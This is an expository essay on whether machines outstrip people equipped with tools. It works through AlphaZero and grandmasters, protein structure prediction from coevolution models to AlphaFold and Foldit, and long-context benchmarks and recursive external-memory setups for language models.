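Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess by playing against itself (*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023). They searched its internal workings for ideas that human games did not seem to contain, and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better the second time. This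 suggests that experts can make some of a program's knowledge their own, though some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles, and four people are too few to show how well this would work for others.

Ordinary players have trained against computers for decades. In *Training with AI* (2023), Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka found that early chess computers improved people's play by giving them an opponent when good human ones were scarce. The computers were imperfect substitutes for human opponents, because people who trained with them had less practice exploiting the mistakes that humans make.

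## Predicting the shapes of proteins

Towell's main example is protein structure prediction. Unlike chess, which people already played well when programs overtook them, this was a problem he says people could not solve at all, even with supercomputers, because they had to take it in small steps. He thinks AlphaFold succeeded by keeping the whole network of interactions "in simultaneous consideration".

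### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. After a cell assembles the chain, the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The digestive enzyme trypsin, for example, has a pocket that grips other proteins while the enzyme cuts them.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the protein's shape is much harder. Experimenters often grow a crystal of the protein and work out its shape from how the crystal scatters X-rays, which can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins were known, out of billions of known sequences.

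People with tools had been finding the shapes of proteins for decades, but they could not reliably predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The obvious method is to simulate the forces between the atoms, but a chain can fold in far too many ways to try them all. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. *Starting at Go* (2023), a history of the field, reports that by about 2010 researchers had begun to turn from pure physics to statistics about how proteins evolve.

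### Positions that change together

Most proteins have relatives in other species, with much the same shape but a different sequence. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein, and their attraction helps hold it together. A mutation that removes one charge weakens the protein, but a later mutation at the other position may repair it. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together. If a researcher lines up thousands of related sequences in rows, with matching positions in the same column, two columns that vary together may therefore belong to amino acids that touch.

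*Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing* (Weigt, White and colleagues, 2009) describes one such pair of positions in a family of bacterial proteins. In two members, a hydrogen bond (a weak attraction between molecules) links the amino acids at these positions. A third has different amino acids at both positions, and their flat rings stack against each other instead.

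Early attempts to use this idea found some real contacts, but also many pairs of positions that were far apart. One reason is that if position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even if they don't touch.

### Correlations at second hand

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a single number describes the amino acid at each position. Positions A and B have a correlation of 0.8, B and C also have 0.8, and A and C have 0.64. The correlation between A and C looks strong enough to suggest a contact. To test this, a researcher can ask how far A and C still vary together among sequences that have the same value at B. The standard formula takes the correlation of A and C, subtracts the product of the other two, and rescales the result:

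(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ √((1 − 0.8²) × (1 − 0.8²)) = 0 ÷ 0.36 = 0

The link between A and C vanishes, so all of it came through B. If A and C had a correlation of 0.9, the result would be 0.26 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.72, and they would probably also have a direct link.

Anyone can do this on paper for three positions. But in a protein with 100 positions, the link between two of them could run through any of the other 98, through several in a row, or through many weak routes that add up. A researcher can't work out the pairs one at a time, because the right answer for each pair depends on the others.

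The solution is to write all the correlations in a square table and invert it, which means finding another table that gives 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else when multiplied by the original. For the three positions, the inverse is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 |
| B | −2.22 | 4.56 | −2.22 |
| C | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

The zeros show that A and C have no direct link. The same operation on a bigger table separates direct from indirect links for every pair at once.

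Positions in a real protein contain letters rather than numbers. With 20 amino acids and a symbol for a gap, there are 21 × 21 = 441 combinations of letters for each pair of positions. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, so a model of all of them has about 2.2 million numbers that must be fitted at the same time. Yet the fit uses only how often each letter appears at each position and how often each combination of two letters appears at each pair of positions, so combinations of three don't have to be counted.

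Towell treats two different difficulties as one. In a joint pattern such as the notebook pages with an even number of 1s, small groups of variables contain no trace of the rule. Contacts in a protein are interactions between two positions and do leave traces in pairs of positions, but telling the direct traces from the indirect ones requires considering the whole protein at once.

That solution also consists of small steps. For 100 positions, the table to invert has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, because researchers can leave out one of the 21 symbols at each position, which leaves 20. Inverting it takes roughly 8 billion additions and multiplications. A clerk doing one per second would need about 250 years, while a laptop needs about a second.

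### Contacts and shapes from pairs

Weigt and colleagues studied two kinds of bacterial protein that briefly touch to pass on a signal, using 2,546 matched pairs of sequences. Their program repeatedly adjusted the strength of every link until the model reproduced the observed frequency of every pair of letters. This was so slow that they could include only 60 positions. That took about four days, and 100 positions would have taken more than a month.

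They checked the results against the known structure of two similar proteins in contact. Of the 408 pairs of positions they could compare, the ten with the strongest direct links were all real contacts. When they ranked the pairs by plain correlation instead, the second pair was not a real contact.

Inverting a table approximates the same calculation and runs thousands of times faster. Morcos, Pagnani and colleagues (2011) used it on 131 families of proteins in *Direct-coupling analysis of residue co-evolution captures native contacts across many protein families*. On average, 84% of the 20 highest-ranked pairs in each family were real contacts. In a typical structure, they could go 52 pairs down the list before fewer than 70% were correct, compared with 5 for plain correlation.

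Some apparent mistakes were informative. In one protein, three of the top 20 pairs were far apart. But seven copies of this protein join to form a ring, and all three pairs were contacts between neighbouring copies.

In *Protein 3D Structure Computed from Evolutionary Sequence Variation*, Marks, Colwell and colleagues (2011) used lists of contacts to work out the shapes of 15 proteins of 48 to 258 amino acids. They started with a stretched-out chain and used standard software to fold it until the amino acids in the highest-ranked pairs were close together. One such pair for every two amino acids was often enough to give roughly the right shape.

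The shapes Marks and colleagues predicted differed from the known shapes by between 2.7 and 4.8 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. These figures leave out the parts that fitted badly, which were small for most of the proteins, but for one protein the figure covered only 47 of 108 amino acids. When Marks and colleagues tried to build shapes from plain correlations, they failed.

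For one bacterial protein, the roughly 600 related sequences available in 1999 would have been enough to predict the structure to within 3.3 ångströms. That result is the best of several hundred attempts, chosen with hindsight, so a researcher in 1999 might not have known which attempt to trust. Still, it suggests that for some proteins people already had the data and the computers, but no one had thought of the right method.

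Marks and colleagues say they did not need to consider interactions among more than two positions. This is strong evidence against Towell's claim that breaking the problem into small groups loses the answer. But an error of three or four ångströms is too large for many purposes, such as designing a drug to fit a protein's pocket, so Towell is right that the problem was still unsolved.

### How AlphaFold works

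In 2018, DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, entered its first version of AlphaFold in a contest called CASP. CASP's organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2* (2023), a review, the first version used a neural network and related sequences to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids, then adjusted the protein's shape to fit those distances. It won clearly, but DeepMind redesigned it completely for the 2020 contest.

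As Jumper and colleagues describe it, the 2020 version works in four stages:

1. It searches databases for related sequences. The largest database covers about 2.2 billion sequences. It also finds known shapes of similar proteins, if there are any.
2. It sets up two tables. One contains the related sequences, and the other, called the pair representation, has a list of numbers for every pair of positions in the protein.
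3. It repeatedly revises each table with the help of the other. It also makes the pairs consistent among themselves, three positions at a time.
4. It turns the result into a position for every atom other than hydrogen.

The third stage relies on the fact that two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. The network uses its information about two sides of each triangle to revise the third. A protein with 100 positions has 4,950 pairs, each of which forms a triangle with each of the other 98 positions, so one round covers about 485,000 combinations.

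The network makes these revisions in 48 blocks and runs each protein through all of them four times. To see how the predicted shape changed, Jumper and colleagues trained extra components to turn each block's output into a shape, giving 192 intermediate shapes per protein. The network had the right shape for one bacterial protein after the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging the pieces of a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19 through nearly all the blocks.

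Towell's phrase "simultaneous consideration" is therefore only partly right. AlphaFold keeps every pair available and lets any of them affect any other, which no person could do mentally. But it reaches the shape through a long series of revisions, each combining a few stored items, so it works somewhat like a clerk with a very large sheet of paper.

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The review *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* (2025) gives overall scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold and 92.1 for the second-place team, led by the biochemist David Baker. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who received his half for designing new proteins.

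People had also supplied much of what AlphaFold needed. According to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* (2021), DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures, nearly everything that experimenters had deposited in a public data bank over half a century. It was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives, although having more than 100 helped little. Jumper and colleagues suggest that the network needs the related sequences to find the rough shape, and can then refine it without them. If so, the related sequences serve much the same purpose in AlphaFold as in the pair models, and much of the extra accuracy comes from what the network has learned from known structures.

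Baker's group soon built a network that combines sequences, distances between pairs of amino acids, and positions in space. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (2021) reports that its accuracy approaches AlphaFold's. The 2020 version of AlphaFold was weak on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins fit together with one another and with DNA, RNA and small molecules (*How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, 2024).

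### Interactions among three or more positions

A defender of Towell could say that AlphaFold improved on the pair models because it found patterns in larger groups of positions. Its design does not rule this out, because many successive small revisions can build up a rule that involves any number of positions, as the example of the clerk who counted switches showed.

The success of pair models doesn't rule it out either, because Weigt and colleagues left out larger groups partly for lack of data. They had 2,546 examples from which to estimate how often each of the 441 combinations occurs at a pair of positions, or about six examples per combination. Three positions have 9,261 combinations, so most could not appear even once.

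But a machine with unlimited working memory would have the same difficulty. Seven positions have about 1.8 billion possible combinations, nearly as many as there are sequences in AlphaFold's largest database, and only a tiny fraction of those sequences belong to any one family. No system can infer a pattern among hundreds of positions directly from so few examples. The system has to assume that the pattern is built from simpler parts or use knowledge from elsewhere, and AlphaFold does both.

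Biologists have tested how much larger groups of positions matter by making many versions of a protein and measuring how well each works. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024) reports that the effects of single positions and pairs were enough to predict the results well, and that groups of three added very little. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that most earlier studies exaggerated the importance of large groups. Many of those studies compared every version with one reference sequence, which made small errors and local quirks look like complicated interactions.

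A reply, *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, accepts that pairs explain almost everything in some of the 20 data sets that Park and colleagues reanalysed, but disputes their general conclusion. Two proteins may stick together only if several contacts form at once. Mutations that each seem to do nothing alone would then have an effect together. That would be a joint pattern of the sort Towell has in mind, though with several positions rather than hundreds. These studies concern protein function, not folding, so they bear only indirectly on AlphaFold.

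### Folding by eye

Before AlphaFold, Baker's group used a program called Rosetta, which needed more computers than the group could afford or house. They asked volunteers to run it at home, with a screen saver that displayed the protein as it folded. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020), Baker says some volunteers wrote to complain that the computer was folding the protein badly and that they could do better. He and a computer scientist turned the program into a game, Foldit.

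In the computer game Foldit, players pull or twist parts of a protein. The software calculates a score for each shape, based on the forces between the atoms, and can make small adjustments automatically. In 2011 players worked on an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Researchers had X-ray measurements of a crystal, but such measurements lack some of the information needed to work out the structure. One way to supply it is to start from a model that is already nearly right, but earlier attempts to find one had failed. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (2011) confirms that a model made by Foldit players led to the solution.

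The enzyme has a little over 100 amino acids, more than any player could have kept track of in working memory. Players didn't need to, because the screen let them judge the shape by eye and the software recalculated the forces whenever they moved part of the chain.

Players have also done well against experts. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (2016) describes a competition to fit a protein into a three-dimensional map of where its electrons are. Trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs competed, and a team of Foldit players produced the most accurate structure when the organisers left out the parts with no fixed shape. The competition tested only one protein, and because the map already contained most of the information about its shape, the result shows skill at fitting a shape to data rather than predicting it from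 a sequence.

AlphaFold has since taken over much of the work of producing first models, and Jumper and colleagues mention that experimenters were already using its predictions this way in 2021. Foldit players now do other things, such as designing new proteins. *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that they also still correct published structures. These corrections suggest that automatic methods still leave errors that people can find by eye, though a series of puzzles is limited evidence for the paper's broader claim that humanity is the greatest untapped potential for science.

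### Whether AlphaFold counts as a tool

Chollet can simply answer Towell that AlphaFold is an external tool, because it is a computer program that people built and can use. A biologist who has AlphaFold can find the likely shape of a protein in minutes, although Towell presents it as something that people with tools could not match.

If every program counts as a tool, however, the substitution claim becomes true almost by definition. A person can do whatever a machine can do by using the machine, unless nobody is able to use it. By that standard, a tourist with a translation program can speak Japanese. We would then learn little from the claim about how far ahead of people machines are, because the same machine would be on both sides of the comparison.

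Chollet's claim is far weaker if only external storage counts. A researcher with AlphaFold's largest database and no program to process it would need about 70 years to look at every sequence for one second. But Chollet doesn't limit his claim to storage, since it also covers speed.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, offer a way to draw a line between these extremes. They place uses of AI on a scale according to how closely the person and the program work together. Their main example is translation, and the same distinctions apply to proteins:

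| Use | Translation | Proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Externalised | A program translates a whole novel by itself | A biologist submits a sequence to AlphaFold and downloads the shape |
| Extended | Someone who knows a little of both languages works through the text with the program and corrects it | A Foldit player moves the chain and reacts to the score |
| Internalised | Someone learns elegant phrases from the program and can then use them without it | A biologist who has studied many predictions can recognise a common fold unaided |

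Hernández-Orallo and Vold count a program as extending a person's mind only in the middle case. They define an extender as something coupled to a person, with benefits that all disappear when it is taken away. They accept that the person may then be worse off than before they had it, like the Turkish students who lost their chatbot. Handing a whole task to a program doesn't qualify, because the person's own thinking has not changed.

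By this standard, a biologist who only downloads a shape has not gained the ability to predict shapes. But the biologist might also change one amino acid, run AlphaFold again, compare the result with an experiment and use the difference to choose the next change. Whether a program does the whole task therefore depends partly on how the person uses it. As a rough test, if someone who knows no biology could take the biologist's place and get an equally good result, the program was doing the whole task.

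To use a calculator, people need to know which operation to choose, as the nursing students who chose the wrong one showed. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore oversimplify when they say that people need to internalise only the buttons. Their claim is closer to the truth for AlphaFold, since a user only has to paste in a sequence.

The writer Magnus Vinding would reject the attempt to separate people from their tools. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he describes human ingenuity as one component in a large system of tools that builds new machines. He cites Intel, which uses computers to design the chips for faster computers. He says that it is "tools all the way down", and counts the brain and its abilities among the tools.

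Vinding's view describes well how people came to predict the shapes of proteins. The result depended on DNA sequencing, X-ray equipment, fast chips, a public data bank and the researchers who designed the network, and giving all the credit to one of them would be arbitrary. His view also corrects Towell's, because it suggests that limited working memory was never the only obstacle. A mind that could think about every amino acid at once, but had no related sequences or known structures to learn from, might have done no better than the physicists' simulations.

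But Vinding's view can't settle the argument between Chollet and Towell. If a person's memory is a tool like any other, there is no internal capacity for tools to substitute for. The claim about tools is informative only if we can say which part of the work the person still does.

Protein structure prediction is most informative on this question when the tool carries out steps that its user chose and could explain. The pair models fit this description because researchers wrote down what they wanted in a few equations, and the computer did billions of sums that a clerk could have done in principle. With this help, people got from a sequence to a rough shape, which counts in Chollet's favour. AlphaFold made the shape precise, but training set the numbers in its network, and nobody chose them one by one. The 192 intermediate shapes show the order in which a protein came together but explain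 little about why, much like the best line of moves that a chess program displays.

A user may also need knowledge that the prediction doesn't supply. In one family of proteins that Morcos and colleagues examined, all of the top 20 pairs were in contact in one member, but seven were far apart in another. They concluded that the second protein probably switches between two shapes, and that its relatives had preserved contacts from the shape not seen in the crystal. AlphaFold's training favours the shape most likely to appear in the data bank. Someone who has only the downloaded prediction may assume it shows the protein's only shape, whereas a biologist who knows that such proteins switch will look for a second.

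## Language models given an external store

Chollet credits machines with unlimited working memory, and Towell assumes that a machine can relate hundreds of variables at once. Researchers can test these ideas on language models, the programs behind chatbots. They can't enlarge a person's working memory, but they can change how much text a model reads at once. They can also give the same model an external store and see how much it helps.

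### Windows, pairs and triples

A model's context window is the text it can use at one time, including its instructions, the user's documents and whatever it has written so far. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, compare windows with the lengths of books. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, enough to hold *The Great Gatsby* three times over. GPT-5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens can hold *War and Peace*, which takes up about 753,000. For three models that Belcak and colleagues measured, generating a token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

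Models combine information from different parts of the window through an operation called attention. For each token, the network calculates how relevant each other token is, then takes a weighted average of what they contain. It therefore compares tokens in pairs, and there are 499,500 pairs in a thousand tokens and about 500 billion in a million. The network repeats this in many layers, each applied to the previous layer's results.

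A network that compares every pair of items can still have difficulty finding relations among three or more. For example, the task might be to find groups that add up to 100 among the numbers 12, 35, 53, 65 and 71. The pair 35 and 65 is easy to find because, given 35, the network can look directly for 65. The trio 12, 35 and 53 is harder because the two numbers added to 35 must total 65, and neither 12 nor 53 can be identified as part of the group without considering the other.

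Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) proved in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* that a single attention unit can tell which numbers in a list belong to a pair whose sum is a multiple of a chosen number, however long the list. A single layer of these units can't do the same for trios unless it grows with the list, by adding units or using more numbers to represent each item.

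More layers help because later layers can combine the results of earlier ones, but nobody knows how much they help with trios. Sanford and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that a network with many layers would also have to grow substantially as the list gets longer. They did prove that the task becomes easy if the members of a trio are always close together, or if the items contain clues about where to find the other two. They think language is mostly like this, so a model can work out who did what to whom from pairs of words and a few clues.

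*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) reports that in small networks trained on the trio task, ordinary attention performed worse than two methods that combine three items at a time, even with more layers and more training data. One of the two methods was the kind of triangle operation that AlphaFold uses.

A model may have a million tokens in its context window, but its basic step for relating them involves only two at a time, fewer than the four variables people seem to manage. This comparison understates the model's ability, because each layer makes all its comparisons in parallel and can average many items at once. Still, a large window doesn't by itself give a machine the ability Towell calls simultaneous composition.

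### Counting across a long text

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models combine many items that are each easy to judge alone. In one part, the model reads a long list of text messages, each with a date and a user's name. It may have to say how many are spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. At 128,000 tokens, the list has about 2,000 messages. A second part uses transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions such as how many times the players rolled the dice.

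Answers that are nearly right earn partial credit if they are numbers. A count that is off by one gets 75% of the marks, and one that is off by two gets 56%. Some of the scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Lists, 8,000 tokens | Lists, 32,000 | Lists, 128,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 26.7 |
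| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

Every model got much worse as the text grew, even though all of these texts fit in the models' context windows. Misjudging individual messages was not the main reason, because scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues put the correct label next to each item, so that the models mostly had to count.

Some of the decline came from questions the models left unanswered. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5 largely because it attempted fewer questions. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of them, against 83% for GPT-5, though it was right more often on those it attempted. Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the questions at that length because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. These scores therefore understate what the models could do if they had a higher output limit or attempted more questions.

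DeepSeek-R1, which scored below chance on the lists, ran out of room apparently because it tried to label every item in writing before answering. A model with unlimited working memory would not need to write the labels down.

The list task can also be broken into small steps. A person who spent five seconds on each of 2,000 messages and kept a tally on paper would finish in under three hours and have to remember almost nothing. The models had the whole list in their context window and often couldn't do as well. The size of the window is therefore a poor guide to how many items a model can combine, and both Chollet and Towell overestimate machines if they mean current language models.

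### Keeping the text outside the model

A model can also work somewhat as the clerk does, with the text in an external store. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put the text in a programming environment and told the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model could then write programs to search the text, cut it into pieces, store intermediate results, and call a language model on any piece and collect the answers. Zhang and colleagues call this arrangement an RLM.

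They compared GPT-5 reading everything at once with GPT-5 as an RLM that passed pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The scores out of 100, with the average cost per question, were:

| Task | Length in tokens | Reading everything | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 ($0.13) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research questions across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 91.3 ($0.99) |
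| Oolong lists | 131,000 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Pairs of entries from Oolong lists | 32,000 | 0.1 ($0.16) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The result for research questions shows only that an external store can hold more than a context window. GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, too few for the thousand documents or for some of the code. The last two tasks are more informative because their full text fit in the window.

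In the task about pairs, the model has to list the pairs of entries that together satisfy a condition. A list of 32,000 tokens has roughly 800 entries, which form more than 300,000 pairs. GPT-5 scored almost nothing when it read the list directly, even though attention compares pairs. To answer, it has to interpret each entry, apply the condition to the pairs and write out a long answer without losing its place. A program can do the last two steps reliably if something else interprets the entries.

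How the work is divided between programs and model calls matters more than the storage. When GPT-5 could write programs but not call a model on the pieces, it scored 36.0 on the Oolong lists, eight points lower than when it read them directly. No simple program can tell what a question is about, so a model without sub-calls tends to search for keywords instead. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and let it run programs, for up to five steps, on the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts. Compared with reading the transcripts directly, it scored 16 points lower with one transcript and 18 points lower with two. As with a person's notebook, search works well when the answer is in a few places and badly when it depends on almost every line.

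Other arrangements sometimes do better than RLMs. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) cites tests in which Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on Oolong lists of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.2 with the full text, 64.4 as an RLM and 71.8 as a coding agent, a program that lets a model work with files and run commands.

Running a model as an RLM can lower its accuracy when it only has to find a single fact. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an independent attempt to reproduce the results, used a task in which the model has to find one phrase or number in a long, unrelated text. DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 both scored 100% when they read the text directly. As RLMs, DeepSeek scored 85% and Kimi scored 90%. DeepSeek's score fell to 70% when its sub-calls could make further sub-calls.

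Costs also varied widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical RLM run was cheaper than the typical direct reading, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer cost far more and raised the average.

### Contradictory memos and matching programs

Newer models have made some of these tests easier, so Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, designed four tasks in which each finding affects where to look next. A model gets credit only if its whole answer is right. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these results:

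| Task | Reading everything | RLM |
|---|---|---|
| Find the 5 people out of 160 who meet every condition | 58% ($0.69) | 44% ($0.66) |
| Find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict others | 44% ($1.17) | 92% ($7.23) |
| Trace an eight-step calculation through 320 records | 94% ($0.65) | 76% ($1.47) |
| Find 5 pairs of equivalent programs among 200 | 44% ($0.78) | 2% ($7.86) |

The memos are the best test of the simultaneity objection because no contradiction is visible in a single memo. In one memo, Ms Lee teaches a certain algebra course. In another, her class is on Monday at 9 a.m., and in a third, the teacher of that course is at work on Friday at 2 p.m. A reader has to combine these three statements, out of 2,500 in the memos, to see the conflict.

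GPT-5.6 Sol found exactly the right 15 memos in 44% of cases by reading. With mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, it found them every time, at half the cost. Pham and colleagues point out that one can turn the statements into a table once and then check every claim against it. Shared names are the sort of clue that makes trios easy, and a program can follow them consistently. Here, an external store with processing was more reliable than a million-token context window.

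The program-matching task gave the opposite result, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing far better by reading everything than as an RLM. Two programs can do the same thing despite looking quite different, or look alike but differ by one symbol. The 200 programs form 19,900 pairs, so a model has to guess each program's purpose to decide which pairs to check carefully. A third arrangement, which let the model search by meaning, raised the score to 52% but cost more than three times as much as direct reading.

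No arrangement did best on all four tasks. Mini-swe-agent had the highest average, 68% compared with 60% for direct reading, but scored only 42% on the search for people. Keeping the text outside the model helps when the model can find a good way to divide the work, but it can hurt when the task depends on connecting related pieces of text, since a model that reads only some pieces at a time may never read the related ones together.

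The benefit also depends on how well the model uses its tools. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) compared two models on eight sets of long tasks. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 when it read directly and 46.1 as an RLM, but the weaker Qwen3-30B fell from 22.6 to 15.3. Qwen3.8-27B also did slightly worse as an RLM on two of the eight sets, including one with texts of only about 31,000 tokens.

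Pham and colleagues found that models that scored low when reading directly usually gained more from external tools, which seems to contradict this. But a model can be bad at reading long texts and still write good programs. For instance, Qwen3.8-27B went from 0% to 38.5% with its best arrangement, while Kimi K2.6 never exceeded 1.5% with any arrangement. Choosing the best of several arrangements after seeing the results also makes the gains look larger.

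Models can learn to use the external text better. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained Qwen3.8-27B on made-up tasks that called for the same ways of dividing the work as the test tasks. Its average score as an RLM rose from 46.1 to 58.5, and it used about half as many tokens. Its context window was no larger, so the improvement came from method. But the researchers had designed the practice tasks with the test tasks in mind, and another model had worked out the methods from examples, so Qwen didn't have to invent them.

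### Universal machines with small windows

The idea of giving a language model an external memory predates these experiments. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) showed that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, could exactly simulate a universal Turing machine if it had a memory to read from and write to. He did this without retraining the model, using prompts as the machine's instructions. The model's answers determined what to store and which prompt came next.

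Without external memory, a language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same answer to the same text has only finitely many possible states, so there are calculations it can't do, however large its context window. Adding external memory lets it, in principle, do any calculation that a computer can, as Turing's clerk can with enough paper.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out that ordinary software did some of the work in Schuurmans's system by interpreting the model's answers. It shows that a language model doesn't need this help if it can keep writing without limit. The model follows 2,027 rules, each depending on only two neighbouring symbols, and adds new symbols to the end of its own text, which in effect serves as its external store. A model with a tiny window can therefore reach the same answers eventually,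 but the result doesn't establish how long that would take.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) prove that a model can split any computable problem into subtasks, and those into further subtasks, so that each needs exponentially less text in the context window than if the model wrote out all its reasoning in one sequence. They also prove that splitting problems this way is more powerful than having the model summarise its work as it goes along. Their proof shows that a suitable way to split the problem exists, but the model still has to find it.

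Summaries may be enough for many practical tasks, though. Belcak and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol frequently replace their working history with a summary and keep the rest in files. They commonly limited the context window to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens, and report little or no loss of accuracy across a wide range of long tasks. In software engineering, performance did not collapse even when the model could take only one action before starting again from a summary, much as Turing's forgetful clerk worked from one note to the next.

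This is good evidence that an external store can substitute for internal capacity when a task divides naturally into steps, as fixing a program usually does. But Zhang, Kraska and Khattab warn that a summary works only if the model can safely forget some of what it has read. And a "short" window of 16,000 tokens still holds about 12,000 words, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

### How far the comparison with people goes

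*PRO-LONG* (2026), which gives a coding agent a searchable log of its past actions, distinguishes information in the context window from information the agent can reach only by using a tool. This is similar to the distinction between a person's working memory and a notebook. But everything in the window stays there word for word, and the model can draw on any of it when it produces the next token. In this respect the window is more like an open notebook than a person's working memory, which holds a few chunks and loses them easily.

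If so, the Oolong results loosely resemble those of the bar chart experiment, in which people could see every bar and still failed to relate five variables. But the charts tested a single complicated relation, whereas Oolong tests thousands of simple judgements, and the models and the people may have failed for different reasons. Nobody has found a numerical limit for language models that corresponds to the limit of about four variables in people.

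Language models also read through their tools much faster than people can. Qwen3.8-27B, working as an RLM before its extra training, made an average of 87 sub-calls per task, which together took in about 443,000 tokens, or roughly 333,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 22 hours just to read that much, and would have forgotten most of the early pages by the end. An external store that makes up for a model's limited context window may therefore be of much less use to a person who has to read everything in it.

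A sub-call is also a fresh copy of a model, and its context window contains only what it is given. Someone with a notebook can't make such copies but could hire 87 readers and divide the text among them. The reading would take about a quarter of an hour, plus the time needed to explain the job and combine the answers.
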